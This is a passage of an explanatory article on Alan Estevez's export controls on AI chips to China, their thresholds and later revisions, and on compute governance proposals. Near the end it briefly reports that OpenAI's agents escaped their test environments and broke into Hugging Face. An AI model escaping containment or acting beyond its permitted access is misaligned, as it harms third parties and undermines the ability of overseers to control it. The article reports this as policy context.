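# Alan Estevez on AI chips as a matter of national security

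## Alan Estevez, his office and the US controls on AI chips

Alan F. Estevez headed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from April 2022 to January 2025. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses, and writes and enforces the controls on them. Under Estevez, it imposed country-wide controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which companies use to train and run large AI models, and then revised or extended those controls three times. Estevez considers these chips a military technology because of the AI they make possible, and he says the controls will delay China without stopping it.

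Estevez had no background in trade law. He spent 36 years at the Defense Department, where he was chief logistician and "number two weapons buyer", as he put it at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). As Principal Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, he oversaw more than 40,000 people and about $300 billion a year in equipment and service contracts, according to Covington, the law firm he later joined. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, recruited him on a 45-minute video call that she refused to end until he said yes. He told that story in January 2025 at another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*). He thought Raimondo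 wanted him partly because he looked at exports from a national security perspective and was "not an export control lawyer".

Estevez has been a senior adviser at Covington since May 2025, in the practices that handle trade controls and US government reviews of foreign investment. His work includes advising companies on complying with export rules.

### The office and its legal tools

BIS is small for its workload. In his *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024*, Estevez said it had 150 enforcement agents for more than 30 million export transactions a year. Licence applications had doubled since 2012, to over 40,000 a year, while the inflation-adjusted budget for the agency's core work had stayed flat since 2010. Staff were still processing licences on a computer system from 2006.

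BIS controls exports mainly through licences. It keeps a list of controlled items, and a company that wants to ship one to a restricted destination must apply for permission. BIS reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set for that item and destination. An application has a real chance under case-by-case review, but under a "presumption of denial" the agencies start from a refusal, and most companies do not bother to apply. This makes approval rates hard to interpret. Critics in 2022 said that BIS approved 95% of licences for China. Estevez told CNAS that the true figure was closer to 67%, and that even this left out sales for which companies never applied because they expected a refusal.

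The Entity List names foreign organisations to which no one may send controlled goods without a licence. Estevez objected to the common label "blacklist" because BIS can still approve a low-end tool for a listed company while refusing a high-end one. By March 2024 the list held more than 800 Chinese entities, over 300 of them added under President Biden.

Both tools would have limited effect without the foreign direct product rule, because factories outside the United States make most advanced chips. The rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software. Estevez gave the example of a Chinese company that designs a chip and expects TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it. TSMC uses American tools and software, so it needs a US licence to make a chip above the US limit and send it to China.

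### October 2022: two tests for a chip

BIS issued the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022. Earlier controls on China had covered military and some dual-use items, and restricted many commercial goods only for military users or companies on the Entity List. The new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) required a licence to send any chip above a set performance level to any buyer in China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also added controls on parts for Chinese supercomputers, created two foreign direct product rules and tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

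The same rule restricted the machines used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres and below and the more advanced kinds of memory, as well as the components China would need to copy those machines. Americans now needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce chips at that level. Estevez said the rule was not aimed at older chips, "things for washing machines and the like".

To count as advanced, a chip had to meet two thresholds. Its processing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800. The total speed at which it exchanged data with other chips had to reach 600 gigabytes per second, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips together, and chips do less work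 when they have to wait for each other's results.

The controls narrowly covered Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI. Its specifications list 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 far exceeded both limits.

Nvidia then built the H800 for the Chinese market. It had the H100's processing speed, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824, more than three times the limit. But Nvidia cut the speed of the links to 400 gigabytes per second, so the H800 exceeded only one of the two limits and could be sold to China without a licence.

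Estevez later conceded that "we didn't get the parameter exactly right". He told CSIS that he had never made a semiconductor and that almost no one on his team had either. To find a better measure, BIS consulted engineers in the Commerce Department's new office for chip subsidies, chipmakers including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap stayed open for about a year, during which Chinese companies bought H800s legally. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used them to train the model that drew attention around the end of Estevez's term.

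### October 2023: total processing performance

The October 2023 rule dropped the link test. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP), the same product of speed and bit length, was 4,800 or more, however slow its links were. BIS uses the chip's speed for ordinary "dense" calculations. Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers, so a TPP calculated from that speed will be double the legal one.

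The table works out the figure for five Nvidia chips from the company's specifications.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP (speed × 16) | Links (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,800 |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H800 because Nvidia improved the chip's memory without changing the processor's speed. Its TPP is roughly 15,800, or 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

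BIS also anticipated that a buyer might combine many small chips, each under the limit, so it controlled some weaker chips if they had enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, the point at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence. The H20 is slow at calculation but has fast memory and links, which suits it to running finished models.

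In 2023 BIS also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List. Foundries abroad then needed a licence to supply them with chips, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid it by having the chips shipped to a subsidiary in Singapore.

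### December 2024 and the AI diffusion rule

By 2024 China was making some advanced chips. It could not buy the best lithography machines, so its factories passed each wafer through older machines several times, a method TSMC had tried in the 2010s. Estevez said the method would ruin a normal business, because many of the chips come out defective, but could work for a factory with state subsidies. BIS aimed its rule of 2 December 2024 at this effort. It restricted more types of chipmaking equipment, as well as the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. It also put Chinese toolmakers, about 120 by Estevez's count, on the Entity List to deny them the parts they needed to copy foreign machines.

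Estevez's last major measure was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), BIS required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, with exceptions that depended on a country's tier. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips almost freely. China and other countries under US arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, which made up most of the world, faced a cap on volume.

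BIS set the ceilings in total processing performance (TPP), and one H100 or H200 chip has a TPP of 15,824. A country in the middle tier could import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of these chips, not counting what approved data centre operators brought in. Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the ceiling. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or 1,700 chips, the number Estevez gave at CSIS. He had in mind a bank building a server farm for its own calculations.

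Larger projects went through "validated end users", companies that BIS approves in advance. These companies could buy many more chips if their data centres met security standards. Global cloud companies could qualify once for many countries if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied states.

The diffusion rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can already download and run. Estevez worried that a developer might place its weights in a foreign data centre with poor security, where they could be stolen.

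The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May BIS under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad remained in force. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig read as a warning that the pause in enforcement had limits.

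### After Estevez

The Trump administration tightened the controls on China and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed a licence, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

The larger step came in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports from the United States to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The threshold for needing a licence is still a TPP of 4,800. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and it appears to have set the TPP limit to include the MI325X, whose specifications give a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer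 Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, is well outside these limits.

Under the conditions, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and they may not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

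Remote access had been a gap in the controls from the start. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without any export taking place. BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) says it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that US authorities suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips. They also suspect the former executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies.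 Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned.

The scandal also revived several bills in Congress. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters story of 13 November carried by The Korea Times, counts at least four. Three are now on course to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed on 3 December.

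The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed the most. The version that House Republicans introduced in December 2025 would have required the government to notify Congress before allowing sales of chips at or above the level of the H20, much as it does for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). According to Faisal, the version now proposed for the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips in data centres abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips after export. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines from allied countries, chiefly those of ASML in the Netherlands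 and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. Negotiators had considered an outright ban on servicing.

As of 4 December 2026, none of this was law. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text of the combined defence bill, so the details could still change. Bloomberg expected the text within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that there was as much as a 65% chance of at least a couple of the measures passing.

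## Estevez's argument that advanced AI chips are a military technology

Estevez has made his case in speeches and interviews, most fully at CSIS on 14 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and in The Wire China's June 2026 interview, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*.

1. AI will make armed forces better at command, targeting and logistics, and it will improve autonomous weapons. Later models will also help with cyber warfare and dangerous biological work.
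2. Developers need advanced chips to build such AI, and a shortage of computing power is one of China's main constraints.
3. The United States should keep its forces better equipped than any adversary's. The Pentagon used to call this "technological overmatch".
4. Commercial technology in China can reach the military, so a ban on sales to military buyers alone would not protect the American lead.
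5. The United States and its allies should therefore supply China with neither the best chips nor the machines to make them.

Estevez spent years buying weapons for the Pentagon, and he thinks of chips in the same way. He told The Wire China that making the best chips or having access to them is "essentially the same as saying here's how we have better radar". The comparison is looser than it sounds because a chip, unlike an installed radar, is no use to an army until engineers have trained a model on it and put the model to use in a weapon or a headquarters. Estevez accepts this, and said in January 2026 remarks published by Covington that the concern was "the outcome of those chips", meaning AI that helps China modernise its forces.

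The argument therefore depends on how reliably AI turns into military advantage. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 CSET report, that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit. He says a country also needs a plan for converting its lead into victory.

Estevez does not dispute China's right to arm itself. In a talk at Georgetown while he was in office, excerpted in WTTL's *Estevez at CSET*, he said that China could modernise its military but "they just can't do it with our stuff", and he included allied technology in that. He judges a control by whether it delays China, not just by whether it avoids complicity. He told CNAS that blocking an American product China could buy anywhere would let officials feel good without reducing the threat.

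### The limits he sets

Estevez says the controls delay China and cost it money but cannot stop it. At CSIS he compared his work to running down an alley "throwing garbage cans behind me", which helps only if the runner keeps running. He wanted the United States to out-innovate China while the controls slowed China down. Raimondo had recently told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". Estevez said she was arguing for investment in American chipmaking and did not think his bureau's work was worthless. Wessner (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

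He also expects the controls to expire. He told The Wire China that they are good "until the Chinese can produce something as good", and that after that they have no purpose. In June 2026 he thought China had not reached that point, though he no longer had access to the information he saw in office. Public estimates support him. In *AI American Dream*, his June 2026 testimony, Feith put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only about 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Estevez's test does not settle what should happen if Huawei matches Nvidia's best chip but can make only a small fraction as many.

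The controls are meant for only the highest-end chips. When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked in 2022 whether the limit would rise as the best chips of that year became ordinary, Estevez said he expected to keep it where it was. Chips improve every year, so a fixed limit covers a growing share of the market.

### From October 2022 to June 2026

Three weeks after BIS issued the first chip rule, Estevez told CNAS that "we do not balance trade with national security". He said he did not coordinate with his trade counterpart at the Commerce Department and that Raimondo's guidance was to protect national security. ChatGPT had not yet come out, and the military uses he listed were mostly in weapon components, such as sensors, radar and the seekers that guide missiles. He also mentioned autonomous vehicles and China's use of AI to suppress its population.

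In his keynote to the BIS conference in March 2024, Estevez called export controls "a national security tool, not an economic protectionist tool". But he warned that acting without allies made the controls less effective, put American companies at a disadvantage and could undermine American leadership in technology.

By January 2025, Estevez's account of the threat centred on large language models. At CSIS that month, he also said that if a control hurt a company so badly that the country lost innovation, "that's a national security risk, too". In June 2026 he applied the same reasoning to the Entity List. He had considered automatically adding the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies but decided against it, partly because some were harmless. Cutting off sales to them would take revenue from American and allied companies, and he thought that loss might damage national security.

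This is less of a reversal than the quotations suggest. In 2022 Estevez already said that the United States had to keep advancing its own technology, and in 2025 he still called national security his "North Star". But he came to treat lost revenue as a security problem when it is large enough to slow American research. His position is now harder to apply, because an official has to compare China's military gain from a sale with America's loss from a ban, and neither is easy to measure.

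### His checklist and the H200

Estevez told The Wire China that his team worked through a list of questions before each major control. They asked what the control was for, whether it was likely to work "or are we kidding ourselves", and whether BIS could enforce it. They also asked how it would affect industry, whether it needed allies and how the adversary would probably retaliate. Estevez gave an earlier version of the list in his 2024 keynote, which included "collateral consequences" but not retaliation.

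Estevez opposes the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip he calls "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". The table applies his questions to a ban on H200 sales.

| Question | A ban on H200 sales to China |
|---|---|
| Aim | To slow the development of AI for China's military |
| Likely success | Good while China cannot make an equal chip; Feith says Huawei's newest still trails the older H100. Weaker if Chinese companies can rent H200s abroad |
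| Enforceability | Partial, because BIS has only about 175 agents and the chips come from factories outside the United States |
| Industry | Nvidia loses Chinese sales, though Estevez says it can find buyers elsewhere |
| Allies | Little new agreement needed, since the foreign direct product rule already covers chips made in Taiwan |
| Retaliation | Uncertain, and a possible threat to President Trump's trade truce with China |

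Estevez may be too relaxed about enforcement. He says smugglers bring in "a little drip here, a little drip there", too little to defeat the controls. But CNAS has estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Those chips provided as much as 40% of the computing power used to train AI models there. Even so, legal sales of the H200 would add to what smugglers bring in.

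Chinese retaliation is harder to judge. Estevez attributes China's controls on rare earths to American tariffs. He argues that if Beijing had been responding to the chip controls, it would have restricted rare earths when BIS issued them. He concedes that China learned to use export controls this way by watching the United States. In January 2026 he expected no significant changes to the American controls that year because of Trump's deal with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. He also accepts that a president could trade some of them away for a larger agreement, as governments do in arms control.

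### Data centres abroad and allied governments

Estevez considers remote access a bigger risk than smuggling. He worried more that Chinese users would rent access to chips in the Middle East than that someone would ship those chips to China.

This is part of why he still defends the AI diffusion rule. He "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors" in it, but he thinks it was right to tie large orders of chips to standards for cybersecurity, physical security and remote access. He would accept the Trump administration's chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on similar terms. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" in a statement quoted by The National. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, warned that pressing countries to choose between the United States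 and China could strengthen China's position.

The remote access rule of November 2026 went further than Estevez had predicted that January. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a step towards closing loopholes that China had used for years.

Estevez disagrees with many who want tougher controls about the MATCH Act. He thinks a blanket use of the foreign direct product rule on allied chipmaking machines would leave no room to negotiate. He had made a similar point at CSIS, where he questioned whether it was wise to impose the rule on a country that hosts American forces and is within range of enemy missiles. He does not reject the rule itself, and he says some governments preferred it to a negotiated agreement because they could blame Washington for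 the lost sales.

He is also less worried than the bill's sponsors about allied companies servicing machines in China. He says that the Chinese can do routine servicing themselves and that the manufacturers have reason to monitor their equipment. He thought it more important to stop major repairs, and he says the United States and its allies did stop them.

### What the Chinese military asks for

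Researchers can check part of the argument because China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests to suppliers. In *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study, CSET examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no orders for high-end Chinese ones. The PLA often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which also used American chips. CSET concluded that controls on named military buyers would probably not be enough. It proposed controlling chips by their technical features instead, but warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. In October 2022, BIS set a limit based on technical features and applied it to every buyer in China.

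Later research supports the decision to look beyond military buyers. CSET's 2025 paper *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that companies outside the traditional defence industry and research institutions were active suppliers of military AI.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the documents with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. The requests match much of Estevez's list. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others concerned targeting, cyber operations and the detection of American ships and submarines. The study does not cover biological research, so it provides no evidence about that part of his argument. Most of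 the projects had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that they were experiments. The researchers could not tell which ones worked.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by McFaul and Bresnick in April 2026, describes hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. PLA units also asked for models from DeepSeek, which had trained them on American-designed chips. The units wanted the models for tasks such as commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and practising cyberattacks. A ban on chip sales to the military would not prevent it from benefiting from American-designed chips through such models. The United States can limit this indirect access only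 by slowing China's civilian AI companies.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers a longer period, from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records, of which more than 540 named a chip model. The A100 appeared most often, in 177 records, although that count includes the time before the United States restricted it. The H100 appeared in 58. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for 474 linked computers for a military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015.

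WireScreen found that the controls had caused shortages and failed tenders but had not cut off supply. The PLA's logistics force, for instance, arranged to buy processing time from a Chinese cloud company. The chips stay in a commercial data centre inside China, so there is no shipment to intercept.

These records are better evidence that the PLA wanted the chips than that it received them. WireScreen says the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, but The Wire China noted that the records do not show whether restricted products reached the military. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won bids to supply organisations with military ties, but it did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Some of the known purchases are very small. For example, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes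 a contract for four A100s for a Chinese research academy.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that China's military does not need American chips. He told CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* in 2025 that China already had plenty of computing power and that its military "simply can't rely on" American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*). In June 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said that China had millions of domestic chips to spare.

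PLA units kept asking for American chips years after the controls began, which contradicts Huang on one point. But the requests do not prove that the PLA depends on those chips. Many of the requests McFaul and Bresnick read were for Chinese technology, and the two researchers could not estimate how much American hardware the PLA uses. "A few dozen" looks too low if the supplier of the 474-computer cluster delivered it with American chips. Nvidia's argument is weakest on the models the PLA gets from civilian companies. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited by The Wire China, developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024.

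### The harm to civilians

If the military relies on civilian AI, controls that slow military AI will also slow civilian AI. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this problem at the CNAS event in October 2022. He said the new rule would foreseeably do large-scale damage to China's economy, perhaps more than to its military, and asked whether Estevez took that into account. Estevez replied that he could consider it but that national security would come first. He said that letting an adversary use American or allied technology "just goes against the grain for me", and added that the rule affected only a small part of the chip industry.

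The point about scope has weakened since then, because AI has spread through the economy and more chips now exceed the limit. In his Georgetown talk, Estevez said that the controls had an economic impact but that this was not their goal. Speaking of biotechnology, he said he was not trying to stop China from curing cancer. But Bateman had asked about foreseeable effects, and good intentions do not reduce those. To answer him, someone would have to estimate how long the controls delay China's military and how much they harm its civilians. The procurement studies contain neither estimate, and the checklist Estevez gave in 2026 covers harm to industry but not to Chinese civilians.

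## How compute governance proposals from AI safety researchers compare with his view

Estevez wants to keep advanced chips away from China because of what its military could do with AI. Many AI safety researchers care about the same chips because they think controlling them could let governments see, and if necessary stop, the training of dangerous AI anywhere, including in the United States. They call this compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to train and run models.

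*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because they are easy to copy. Compute is easier to govern for four reasons. A large training run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can withhold them. Computing power is easy to measure. Only a few companies design the chips, make them or build the lithography machines, so a regulator has few to watch.

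Export controls mostly work by withholding chips. Sastry and colleagues describe twelve possible mechanisms, including mandatory reports on training runs, an international chip registry and hardware that enforces limits remotely. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which are desirable. They also say that compute governance is probably not enough for specialised military AI, which can be dangerous without using much compute. That is awkward for Estevez, because some of the uses he listed in 2022, such as the seekers that guide missiles, may be of this kind.

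### The officials behind the controls

The chip controls came partly from researchers who had studied chips as a point of leverage over AI. According to The Wire China's *walling off china* (2025), the two most influential institutions outside the government were the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, and CSET, a Georgetown research centre then led by Jason Matheny. The commission recommended export controls on China in 2021. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking machines going to China.

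By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They began with chipmaking equipment and extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, before Estevez took office that April, so Estevez's job was to turn the White House's decision into rules that BIS could enforce.

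These officials wanted to protect America's lead in AI, which they thought critical for national security. Chhabra later joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

Estevez's reason is narrower and does not depend on how soon AI surpasses people. Even a modest improvement in an adversary's weapons would be enough to support his argument.

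### Reporting and licensing

BIS came closest to the safety researchers' approach in September 2024, when it proposed requiring American developers to report to it every quarter. The reports would have covered very large computing clusters and any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure the diffusion rule later used for model weights. Developers would also have reported their security measures and the results of safety tests, but they would not have needed BIS's permission to proceed. The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, before BIS had issued a final rule.

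A reporting duty of this kind fits Estevez's later warnings about cyberattacks and dangerous biological work better than an export control does, because an American model could help with either, just as a Chinese one could.

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a more detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish each category's share of compute after an independent auditor had checked the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. A threshold for single training runs would miss much of that 64%, which includes thousands of small experiments. Larsen and Dean would then cap the share spent on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that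 a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They admit that it is hard to define which work counts.

Under a licensing system, the government could also refuse permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes such a power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues for slowing AI development but opposes a pause. He wants Congress to let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

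Amodei would base that decision on what a model can do, not on how much compute went into it. Parekh (2026) reports in a newsletter post, *AI: Pacing 2.0*, that Amodei had floated both methods in September and came to prefer capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers compute caps and warns that regulators are not yet good enough at assessing risk to avoid contested judgement calls. Compute has a practical advantage because a regulator can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but can test the model's abilities only once the model exists.

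### Chips that verify their location or use

A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying quickly to a coded message from a trusted server. It signs the reply with a key stored in its hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The Chip Security Act could introduce such checks, which would partly make up for BIS's shortage of agents.

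Verifying what a chip is doing is harder. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways for a chip or data centre to reveal that it is running a large training job without exposing the company's code or data. They also discuss chips that start such a job only if several parties approve, and physical limits on how fast chips can exchange data. The link-speed limit in the October 2022 rule was similar, but it did not stop DeepSeek from training a leading model on H800s.

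### An international limit on training

The most ambitious proposals would limit training worldwide. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has since produced a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

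Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make models more capable without more compute.

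To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and move any group larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but under three weeks to pass 10²², so someone could break the approval rule unnoticed with a group too small to require monitoring.

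A limit set with superintelligence in mind also suits Estevez's purpose poorly. In May 2025, a Chinese military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. Estevez's controls would block that sale, but sixteen is the most H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

The disagreement is partly about whose AI is dangerous. Estevez's controls do not limit what an American company trains at home, because the harm he wants to prevent is an adversary's army with equipment as good as America's. Scher and colleagues think that no one knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, so one built in either California or Beijing could cause human extinction. Their limits apply equally to American companies for this reason. Like Estevez, they also worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

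Estevez would drop the controls once China can make equally good chips, whereas Scher and colleagues would keep theirs until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say might take decades. If Huawei matched Nvidia, MIRI's agreement would become harder to enforce and, in its supporters' view, more urgent.

Amodei combines parts of both positions, wanting limits on American developers and tight controls on China. The November essay calls for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that on China, Amodei asks for the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Estevez opposes the MATCH Act, so Amodei is tougher than Estevez in at least one respect.

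### One training run in three places

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal. This would take about 65,000 H200s three months at 40% of their rated speed. The table shows how each approach would treat the training run if the developer were an American lab, a Gulf company using a vetted local data centre, or a Chinese lab renting chips in Malaysia.

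| Approach | American lab at home | Gulf company, vetted data centre | Chinese lab renting in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls as Estevez favours them | No restriction | Allowed if the site meets rules on security and remote access | Blocked, if someone identifies the real customer |
| Reporting duty, as BIS proposed in 2024 | Lab reports the run and goes ahead | Not covered | Not covered, unless cloud companies must report too |
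| Location checks on chips | No effect | Show that the chips have not left the Gulf | Show nothing wrong, because the chips are where they should be |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Estevez's approach helps most in the Malaysian case, where location checks don't help at all. The remote access rule of November 2026 should cover a run of this size, but a Chinese lab could rent through an intermediary, so the rule depends on the operator knowing who its customers are.

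If the training run took place in the Gulf, it would need more chips than the diffusion rule allowed a middle-tier country to import without an approved operator. Estevez's conditions cover who can access the chips and whether someone could steal the model, so a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen would meet them if the building was secure.

Export controls do not restrict the American lab, which looks like a serious omission after the events of 2026. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Estevez never offered export controls as a remedy for this kind of accident, but anyone who thinks such accidents are the main danger needs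 a different policy.

### Rivalry and cooperation

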